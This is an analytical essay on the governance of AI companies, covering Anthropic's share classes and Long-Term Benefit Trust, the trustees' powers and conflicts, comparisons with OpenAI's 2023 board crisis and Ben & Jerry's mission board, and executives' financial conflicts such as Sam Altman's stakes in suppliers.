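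An investment fund that bought a tenth of all the Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because Class A has 49.9% in total. It could not elect any of the four trust directors because Class A shareholders have no vote on them. It could not elect any of the other three either, because the founders' one share would outvote all the Class A shares combined, by 50.1% to 49.9%. The fund could still sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission.

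The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which puts their total somewhat above 50.1%. But Class F votes as a block only when a majority of the founders still in the group agree. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, Class F also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. In a deadlock, the fund's tenth of the Class A shares therefore determines a tenth of the total vote. A yes-or-no question always produces a majority when all seven founders vote, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a departure.

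As founders leave, power becomes more concentrated among those who remain. Directing the Class F share takes four members when there are seven, but only two when there are three. Class F ends only after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Until then, two people who own very little of the company could cast a majority of the general vote.

After that, Class A holders will gradually fill the three seats themselves. The board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Many companies once used this arrangement to discourage takeovers, because a bidder has to win more than one annual election to replace most of a board. At Anthropic, a bidder could not win a majority through these elections, because the trust would still fill four seats and Class T has no expiry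 date.

The offering also made outside investors less of a threat to the trust and the founders more of one. In 2023 the investors had a director of their own, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital held that seat in October 2026. The founders' share now decides who fills it. Anthropic's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well be. But two of them run the company, so the trust now shares control of the board with the management it is supposed to keep to the mission.

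### The seat that staff can decide

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the filing, calls one of the trust's four directors the "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee may withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

This arrangement could decide a close vote on the seven-seat board. For example, the trustees might want Anthropic to hold back a very profitable model while the founders disagree. With every seat filled, the trust would win four to three if all four of its directors supported the delay, but it would lose by the same margin if the designated director sided with the founders' three. The trust could try to replace that director, but the committee could refer the removal to the staff. In such a dispute, the trust and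 the founders each control three seats outright, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh.

The employees have a financial interest because they commonly receive shares as part of their pay. Many of them also joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might well support the trust. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave, though they had no formal power over it. Anthropic has given its staff a formal say over one seat. This is more orderly and might make a mass walkout less likely, but it also means that trustees without a financial stake can lose to voters who have one.

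Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic as well as its president and board chair, helps decide whether such a vote takes place. She sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choices. A company listed on Nasdaq would normally need independent directors in that role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

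The trust's majority has also been smaller in practice than on paper. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops suggests that the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust (the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Razavi). The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most.

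Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trust is entitled to appoint a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a number that includes vacant seats. The trustees could therefore have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone. Finding a suitable director may be slow, especially if the person first has to sell shares in a competitor, but five months is a long time for the trust to go without its main source of power during preparations for one of the largest share sales ever.

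### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic announced that large enough majorities of its shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. The required majorities would increase as the trust's power grew.

AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, objected in May 2024 that outsiders could not tell how much the shareholders' power to overrule the trustees weakened the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the majorities the shareholders needed, and Amazon and Google might own enough of the company to reach them easily. It was also unclear who the directors and trustees were, and whether the trust had elected the director it was due to choose in late 2023. The shareholders might never need to use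 their power, because trustees who knew they could be overruled would avoid provoking them. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details private because they would look bad. It did not claim that the trust should be all-powerful, and accepted that another group might need to step in if the trust broke down.

Anthropic has since addressed several of these points. It has named the directors and trustees. The trust has elected directors and has the right to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which carry no general vote, so there is much less reason to fear that these two large suppliers could abolish the trust.

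Before the offering, holders of 85% of the shareholders' voting power could reportedly change the trust without its consent. The new share classes would greatly alter the effect of such a threshold. If it applies to the general vote as it now stands, the founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9% from Class A, which is about 70% of all the Class A votes. Class A has only 49.9% without the founders, so investors who disliked the trust could not remove it alone. The founders would also need support from investors, many of whom might welcome the trust's removal.

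Staff support may give the founders an easier way to overrule the trust. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a close reading of the filing, lists among his main takeaways that the founders can do this if the employees agree (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The rule on the designated director is a clear example. It can deny the trust the fourth vote it needs to win a disagreement, though it does not abolish the trust or affect its other three seats. Popular AI adds that Class E shares, which only employees hold, vote on specified protections, which suggests that staff have a say in more than one seat.

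The charter in force in early October contained no way for shareholders to override the trust. The trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several other share classes agreed. From this, loops infers that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement was also private, and loops thinks it could conceivably limit whom the trust may appoint. In October, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed, so AI Lab Watch's central complaint had gone unanswered for more than two years.

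Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. KSL reports that if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. This protection is weak. Anthropic created the trust because it thought Delaware law was not enough, and that law accepts almost any balance between mission and profit that an informed board chooses.

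### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, of the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures US. Only Shah, who chairs the trust, is still a trustee. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

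Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Madison accepted that other branches could appoint judges because permanent tenure would free judges from depending on whoever appointed them. Trustees lack that protection and need their colleagues' support every year to stay. However, management has no vote on whether they stay, although it is consulted about new trustees.

In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled, by Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah and Fontaine run organisations and Stubbs is a professor, so at least three of the four have to fit overseeing Anthropic around another demanding job.

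Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested. The trust's share earns nothing, so any fees they receive must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from Anthropic. A modest fixed fee would be a much weaker incentive than shares, because it would not rise with the company's value. The prospect of a job at Anthropic could be a stronger incentive than such a fee. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee, Shah praised his experience in law, governance and international affairs. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

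If trustees can move into senior posts at Anthropic, each of them has a possible reason to stay on good terms with its executives. That is a conflict of interest even if no one behaves badly. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee, and his experience plainly suits the new job. Requiring former trustees to wait a few years before working for the company would remove most of the problem with few drawbacks.

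Mowshowitz thinks the trust lacks expertise in AI safety and "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds fit his description. Their fields are global health, national security, economics and physics, and unlike Christiano, none of them built a career on keeping advanced AI under control. The board does not supply this expertise either. In October its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, whose background is in finance and the White House.

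There is a case for choosing people who have led institutions outside AI. The trustees do not test models, and choosing directors is a skill in itself. A drug company's chief executive knows a lot about deciding when a dangerous product is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's 2023 board included people who had thought hard about AI risk, but it prepared badly for dismissing Altman. Someone like Bernanke, who ran a central bank through a financial crisis, might have handled the dismissal better.

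But skill at confronting management is useful only if trustees can tell when a confrontation is necessary. If executives say that a model's safeguards are adequate, trustees without technical knowledge have to rely on those executives or on someone they trust to check. One or two specialist trustees, or a small technical staff that Anthropic could not dismiss, would be enough to give the others a second opinion.

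### What the trust has done

Most of the trust's known actions have been electing directors and replacing departing trustees. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or forced management to reverse a decision. The trust may never have had cause to intervene, it may have prevailed in private, or its trustees may be reluctant to use their power.

The trust's advisory work is even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic consults the trustees before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy and sends them reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before release. If the company consulted them in February 2026, the trustees knew beforehand that it planned to drop its general promise to pause. Outsiders do not know whether they objected.

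The best-known case of the trust's influence is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which the trust reportedly encouraged. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The company instead gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

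Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model while its rivals kept selling theirs. On one reading, this was the kind of restraint the trust was set up to produce. Most of the people a surge in cyberattacks would hurt had never dealt with Anthropic and could not have bargained for protection.

On the other reading, a limited release was simply good business. Every potential customer learned that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell, and the company grew closer to large organisations with a lot of software to protect. It also avoided the lawsuits and political anger that would have followed a serious attack. The sacrifice was short, since on 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

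Both readings could be right, since a cautious decision can also be profitable. The delay of about two months is equally consistent with Anthropic needing time to build safeguards and with it wanting publicity before a launch. An estimate of the sales Anthropic gave up would help to distinguish the two. What the executives wanted before they heard from the trustees matters more for judging the trust. If they already favoured a limited release, the trust agreed with a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway. If they had planned to sell the model to everyone, a few trustees without a financial stake in the company changed what it did with its most valuable product. The trustees could show which it was by publishing their advice once it was no longer commercially sensitive.

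## The record of boards appointed to protect a company's mission

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its trustees have ever stopped something its executives wanted to do. Two other boards with a similar job openly opposed the people who ran or owned the business, and both lost. One was OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The other looked after the social mission of the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that both defeats should worry anyone who relies on such boards to protect an investment or the public.

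### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardian" for a person whom investors did not choose and who may override them for the sake of a company's mission. They describe guardians as "agents without principals". An ordinary director is the shareholders' agent, so they can vote her out, and the company can tie her pay to the share price. Neither investors nor humanity can vote a guardian out, and a company cannot design a bonus for benefiting humanity because the goal is too open-ended.

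Most critics expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little. Weiss gives two reasons. First, startups need money, computing power and expertise, and whoever supplies these can put pressure on guardians who hold formal control. Even a guardian who cares only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Second, guardians tend to know less than insiders, so they may miss a danger even when they have no conflict of interest.

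Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but think they may also do too much. A guardian who loses nothing when a decision goes wrong, and who can't be removed, may take a stand that costs investors a fortune without helping the mission. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians believe the mission requires. Harm to investors alone would not show that the arrangement had failed, since guardians exist to give up profit for the mission when necessary.

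### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes as well as to make money. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To win the deal, Unilever accepted a structure that Fried and Reiter believe no company had tried before.

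Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations. An eleven-member board would have "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever filled two of the seats. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only by a majority of their own group.

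For about twenty years the board and Unilever kept their disputes largely private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever.

The open fight was over sales in Israel. Since the late 1980s a local licensee, Avi Zinger, had sold the ice cream there and in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In about 2014 activists began pressing the board to end sales in that territory, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, and according to Fried and Reiter he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location.

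On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to the sentence and told NBC News so the same day.

Many American states have laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued, as did others in Israel and the United States. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the directors could no longer stop him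 from selling it there.

After the board sued over the transfer, Unilever agreed in December 2022 to provide $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, or on direct help for them. But Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, which an arbitrator found reasonable, and then her second. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had also failed to pay the farmers and had blocked its public statements.

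Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms and counted time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the claims against Unilever and part of an eighth, as Inklebarger (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*. He ruled that Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The disputes over payments and control of the board continue, with Magnum as the main defendant.

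Days later the company named three new independent directors and indicated that it would replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) quotes Cohen as saying the dispute is about whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

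### Did the directors have too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter think the guardians had too much freedom, but the same events can equally be read as showing that they had too little power. In Madison's terms, the directors had the motive to resist but lacked the legal means. Unilever chose the chief executive, who controlled the website where the board's decision appeared. It transferred the Israeli business against the directors' wishes, and its successor rewrote the rules so that they lost their seats. When the directors went to court, they learned that their written powers did not include the right to sue on the company's behalf.

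Fried and Reiter call these directors "fully insulated" because the owner had no agreed way to dismiss them. They acknowledge in a footnote that Magnum's term limit may suggest otherwise, but reply that the directors were challenging its legality and that everyone had treated the board as unaccountable for more than four years. Their reply fairly describes how the parties behaved, but it doesn't explain the result. If the board had been able to veto the transfer to Zinger, as the OpenAI Foundation can veto a sale of OpenAI's material assets, Unilever could not have used the transfer to defeat the directors' aim. The case could therefore support giving guardians more power as easily as giving them less.

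The dispute over Ben & Jerry's board is evidence that vague missions lead to disagreement. The company's governing documents listed eleven priorities for the board, including sustainable farming, charitable giving and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter think a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict went beyond this, but the directors thought it was part of their responsibility for the social mission. OpenAI's phrase "benefits all of humanity" is less specific than that list, so a future director could use it to support almost any policy.

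The investors' losses are hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the news story the paper cites for the fall is about rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1 per cent of a company worth about $150 billion. The board's decision clearly cost Unilever money and caused it a great deal of trouble, but most of the fall in its value may have had other causes.

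### Foundations that need the profits

Charitable bodies whose boards choose their own members control several large listed companies that have had no comparable crisis. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors not elected by employees at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both cases might suggest that investors and boards appointed to protect a mission can coexist.

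Fried and Reiter reply that these guardians want much the same thing as investors. The Hershey Trust supports a school, and its trustees would breach their duty to keep money flowing to the school if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four purposes: to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, to support medical research, to support diabetes work in Danish hospitals, and to pay for scientific, humanitarian and social projects. The foundation can meet the first by keeping control of the board, but it needs continued cash from the company for the other three.

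The interests do not match perfectly. The paper cites the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who found that the trust's control imposes some costs on Hershey's other shareholders. But neither controller has a mission that regularly requires it to turn down profitable business.

Many successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, belong to foundations of this kind, and Fried and Reiter think their reasoning applies to most or all of them. They quote Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, scholars of nonprofit control of companies, who found that Novo Nordisk maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do. Fried and Reiter offer no figures of their own on the profitability or survival of foundation-owned companies, so their comparison rests on the foundations' purposes. It still supports the conclusion that a self-appointed board can oversee a successful business for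 decades, but has little reason to hold back a profitable product that might hurt strangers if its charity depends on the dividends.

The OpenAI Foundation now holds a 26% stake in OpenAI and a warrant, so it has more to spend when the company's value rises. Fried and Reiter accept that this may make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit. If so, investors face less risk of another crisis like the one in 2023, but the public has a weaker check on the company.

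Other companies controlled by mission bodies, such as the engineering group Bosch, the software maker Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia, avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can hardly do without such investors.

### What three companies can prove

After these exclusions, Fried and Reiter have three companies left: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They classify the guardians at the first two as fully insulated, and say both boards caused double trouble. Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a fairly low rate of failure. If only 22% of all such boards failed, the chance that the first two would both fail would still be 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. The calculation also treats the two companies as a random sample, although Fried and Reiter already knew both outcomes when they defined the group.

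The paper says that guardians may work well for a time or even indefinitely, and it leaves open whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Fried told Gioino that he was not saying the guardians "did the wrong thing". The paper's firmest prediction is that few other companies will choose such boards. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each left OpenAI to found a company, and neither set up such a board.

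OpenAI's crisis fits the definition of double trouble less well than the ice cream case does. Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they doubted his commitment to safety. He returned, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left too. Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati among those researchers. But the directors said they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply have disliked him. Sutskever and Murati also both signed the letter demanding his return, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed if the board had never acted.

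Investors did not suffer a lasting loss either, although the directors endangered them. OpenAI is now worth more than ten times what it was before the crisis, though some of the increase is newly invested money. The paper's definition includes cases where investors were endangered without being harmed, but these are weaker evidence than cases where they lost money.

Investors may also have agreed to this risk, since OpenAI had told all of them that the mission took precedence over profit and that they might lose everything they invested. During the crisis, an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". If a board blocked a model that would have earned $50 billion and caused $200 billion of damage to other people, it would be doing its job even though shareholders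 would be $50 billion worse off.

Outsiders would find it hard to recognise such a success, because they would see the lost revenue but not the damage avoided. Quiet successes also attract less attention than public fights. Few people outside Vermont would have heard about the Waterbury factory, and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only in court. A record made up of famous crises therefore tends to make guardians look worse than they are.

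Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two developers have guardians, the public gains little, because rivals without them will take whatever business the guardians refuse. This argument doesn't depend on counting failures. It is convincing when several companies have similar models, but weaker when the company with guardians is well ahead, because a delay then gives everyone else time to prepare. It also supports a rule for the whole industry at least as well as it supports abolishing guardians.

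A note on the paper's title page discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. It does not identify the dispute or the side that hired him. Under Thompson's definition, this may be a conflict of interest even if it did not affect the analysis. The paper documents the main events with news reports and court filings from both sides, so readers do not have to rely on Fried's word for them. Readers have more reason to be cautious about the paper's judgements, such as whether the Ben & Jerry's directors had gone beyond their mission.

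### The remedy Fried and Reiter prefer

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has the better design because its failsafe lets a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the trustees. They acknowledge that the failsafe also makes trustees more likely to do too little, for fear of being removed. Other rules weakened the trustees further. Under the charter they examined, some matters could require the approval of either an investors' director or 61% of the board, so the trust's four directors out of seven (57%) could not approve them alone.

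Fried and Reiter expect that investors would not remove the guardians if humanity were really in danger. But companies appoint guardians because they doubt that investors will protect the public in such cases. Investors might fail to recognise the danger, or each might think their own vote would make no difference. This concern is probably less urgent since Anthropic's public offering, which left the trustees with more to fear from the founders than from outside investors.

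### Does money win under every structure?

Lévesque compares the conduct of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their legal forms and arrives at the older criticism, that structures meant to protect a mission do too little. The three companies make similar products and promises, but Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI is controlled by a charity and Anthropic has a trust. OpenAI has also changed its form twice. If structure mattered a great deal, the companies should behave differently from one another, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed with its form.

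She thinks the companies put money ahead of the mission whenever the two conflict, because they need so much capital. OpenAI lost about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep investors willing to cover the difference, even if its charter puts the mission first.

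Several well-known decisions fit this conclusion. Google ended the talks in which DeepMind's leaders asked for more autonomy. OpenAI removed the caps on its investors' returns. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, although the reasons it gave were unrelated to revenue. However, similar behaviour does not prove that governance structure is irrelevant. Competing companies copy one another, so a rival's launch can push well-governed and badly governed companies in the same direction.

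One clear exception would also disprove a claim about every conflict. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview may be one, but outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up. The AI Now Institute, which published Lévesque's work, reports that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said Anthropic's account of the vulnerabilities left out many details needed to verify the company's claims. OpenAI's delays to two models and its pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in are exceptions, but it is unknown how much the company gave up.

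OpenAI's restructuring is a better test. After talks with two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI only because it had begun as a charity, and DeepMind's leaders had no such official to turn to when Google refused them. Investors still got the profit caps removed, so commercial interests prevailed on much of what was in dispute. But the charity kept the right to appoint every director, which it would probably have lost if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company.

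These cases contradict the claim that money always wins, but not the more modest claim in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque's (2026) summary of her findings, that corporate structure "alone" does not make AI companies keep to their missions. She expects stock market listings to further weaken their incentives to do so, while giving outsiders two new ways to influence them, shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies.

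Activist shareholders usually win by threatening to replace directors. At Alphabet and Anthropic, the founders can outvote activists, who would have to rely on publicity or, at Anthropic, on a lawsuit over the directors' duty to balance profit and mission. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet.

Securities law may be more useful because it penalizes misleading statements. A listed developer that tells investors it tests every model thoroughly, while knowing that it does not, risks having to compensate them. The Ben & Jerry's dispute led to an early test of this approach, when investors sued Unilever for allegedly misleading them about the risks of the decision on Israel and of its conflict with the board. The court dismissed the case because the investors had not shown an intent to deceive or something close to it, which American securities law requires. Even a successful case of this kind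 would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, but not people injured by an unsafe product.

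## Executives, staff and suppliers with money at stake

Few of the decisions that make an AI model safer or more dangerous reach a board, let alone a court. Managers and engineers make them every week, such as when they decide how long to test a model or which odd results to investigate. If their pay rewards putting revenue first, they don't need to be told to do so.

### Paying for the task that can be counted

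*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay gives teachers a reason to work harder, but also a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. The paper shows that critics who preferred a fixed salary could be right even when the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for the same person's time.

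Suppose an engineer at an AI company divides a 40-hour week between features that bring in revenue and safety tests. She gets satisfaction worth $200 from the first hour of either, and $5 less from each further hour. On a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours on each. The company can count revenue but has no good measure of safety, so it offers her a bonus for each hour of revenue work. At $50 an hour, she moves to 25 hours on revenue and 15 on safety. At $100, she spends 30 hours on revenue and 10 on safety, and at $200 she spends all 40 on revenue.

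The engineer still cares as much about safety as she did at the beginning, and no manager has asked her to test less. In this example, the bonus changes how she divides her work but not how much she does. Real bonuses may also make people work longer, so an employer has to weigh the extra effort against the distortion in how they divide their work.

Shares work much like the bonus. An OpenAI engineer who owned 0.001% of the company would have $12.5 million at its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a 1% rise in that valuation would add $125,000. Shares reward some kinds of safety, because an accident that brought lawsuits would lower the price. They give her much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, or harm that appears after she has sold her shares.

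Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing work so that one person does the measurable tasks for pay that depends strongly on results, and another does the rest for a steadier wage. For an AI company, that would mean a safety team whose pay did not depend on the share price. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should restrict outside business most tightly when the inside work is hard to measure. A salesperson can be allowed some outside business because her commission gives her a reason to keep selling, whereas an official on a fixed salary has no similar incentive. By this reasoning, a chief executive whose job is to benefit humanity should have very few outside interests, because nobody can measure that benefit.

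### Sam Altman's other companies

Sam Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no direct stake in OpenAI. He has an indirect one through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a stake worth about $30 billion in May 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). A cautious decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost Brockman $300 million on paper.

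Altman's money is mostly in other companies, and some of them deal with OpenAI. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine such companies, in which Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists his largest holdings as $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

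Helion is the most serious case. Altman appears to own nearly a third of the company, which has no revenue and which private investors have valued at $5.4 billion. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed a first agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were exploring a larger deal.

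Altman recused himself only from the last stage of a process he had started. By then the directors knew that their chief executive wanted the deal, and the staff who negotiated it presumably knew that he owned much of Helion. A company with no sales is valued on what investors expect it to sell, so a promise from a customer as large as OpenAI could greatly increase Altman's wealth before Helion delivered any power. The deal may still be a good one, since AI companies badly need electricity, but Thompson argued that outsiders should not have to guess when there is a conflict of interest.

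Altman used the word "recusal" loosely when defending his role in OpenAI's deal to use content from Reddit. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, and Musk's lawyer said he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations that May. Altman answered that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room, which he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He was describing supervised negotiation, whereas recusal means stepping aside. He had sold the shares by the end of 2025, which removed the conflict.

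Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, which is small given the company's place in the headlines. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from Cerebras in a contract worth $10 billion according to Reuters and $20 billion according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. In late September Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week after OpenAI chose Nvidia's chips for a fast version of one of its models, according to a Chinese market report, 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026) reports that Altman then publicly called Cerebras a "close partner" and that the shares rose by as much as 9.5% on the next trading day.

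At the year-end value of his stake, that rise was worth about $300,000 to him. Forbes estimates his wealth at $4 billion, so the gain was probably not why he wrote the post. The choice of Nvidia also went against his interest as a Cerebras shareholder, which is some evidence that OpenAI chooses chips on their merits.

The *Report Card* says that Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, also own Cerebras shares, and that the software company run by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, is an OpenAI partner. These interests matter because Altman's main answer to the charge of self-dealing is that the board approves these contracts. That answer depends on the independence of the directors who vote, and it would be stronger if OpenAI published which directors had stepped aside from each decision.

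The court never ruled on these dealings, because Musk had sued too late. In May 2026 ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents closely before any public offering. A committee of the House of Representatives asked Altman about OpenAI's policies on conflicts. A simple rule requiring executives to sell any large stake in a supplier, or the company to buy elsewhere, would prevent most of the problem in future. Private shares such as Helion's are hard to sell, but Cerebras shares have traded publicly since May.

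### What a pledge changes

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares and that, according to Anthropic's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders have not set the timing or chosen the recipients.

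At the $83 offer price, the pledged shares would be worth about $112 billion. The founders would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each. If the share price rises by 10%, a founder who holds $20 billion in shares and intends to keep the pledge gains $400 million personally and $1.6 billion to give away. The founder still has a large personal interest in a higher price, and the money for charity adds another interest, as it does at the OpenAI Foundation. In October, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) used the last private price. A month later, each stake was worth about $6 billion more, and nobody had given up any votes.

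Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", not as a remedy for conflicts of interest. Giving away $112 billion would reduce that concentration somewhat. The pledge also exposes the founders to Elster's consistency constraint, since breaking such a public promise would be humiliating. But it does very little to check their decisions today. An irrevocable gift to independent charities would do more, because a founder could no longer take the money back or decide when to sell.

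A donor who irrevocably gives away shares may still keep the votes attached to them. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have already given Amodei irrevocable power to vote them, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Those votes would matter mainly if the founders were deadlocked over their controlling share.

### Suppliers without votes

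According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, not counting a small dilution from extra shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that neither company has a general vote and that a contract caps Google's holding at 15%.

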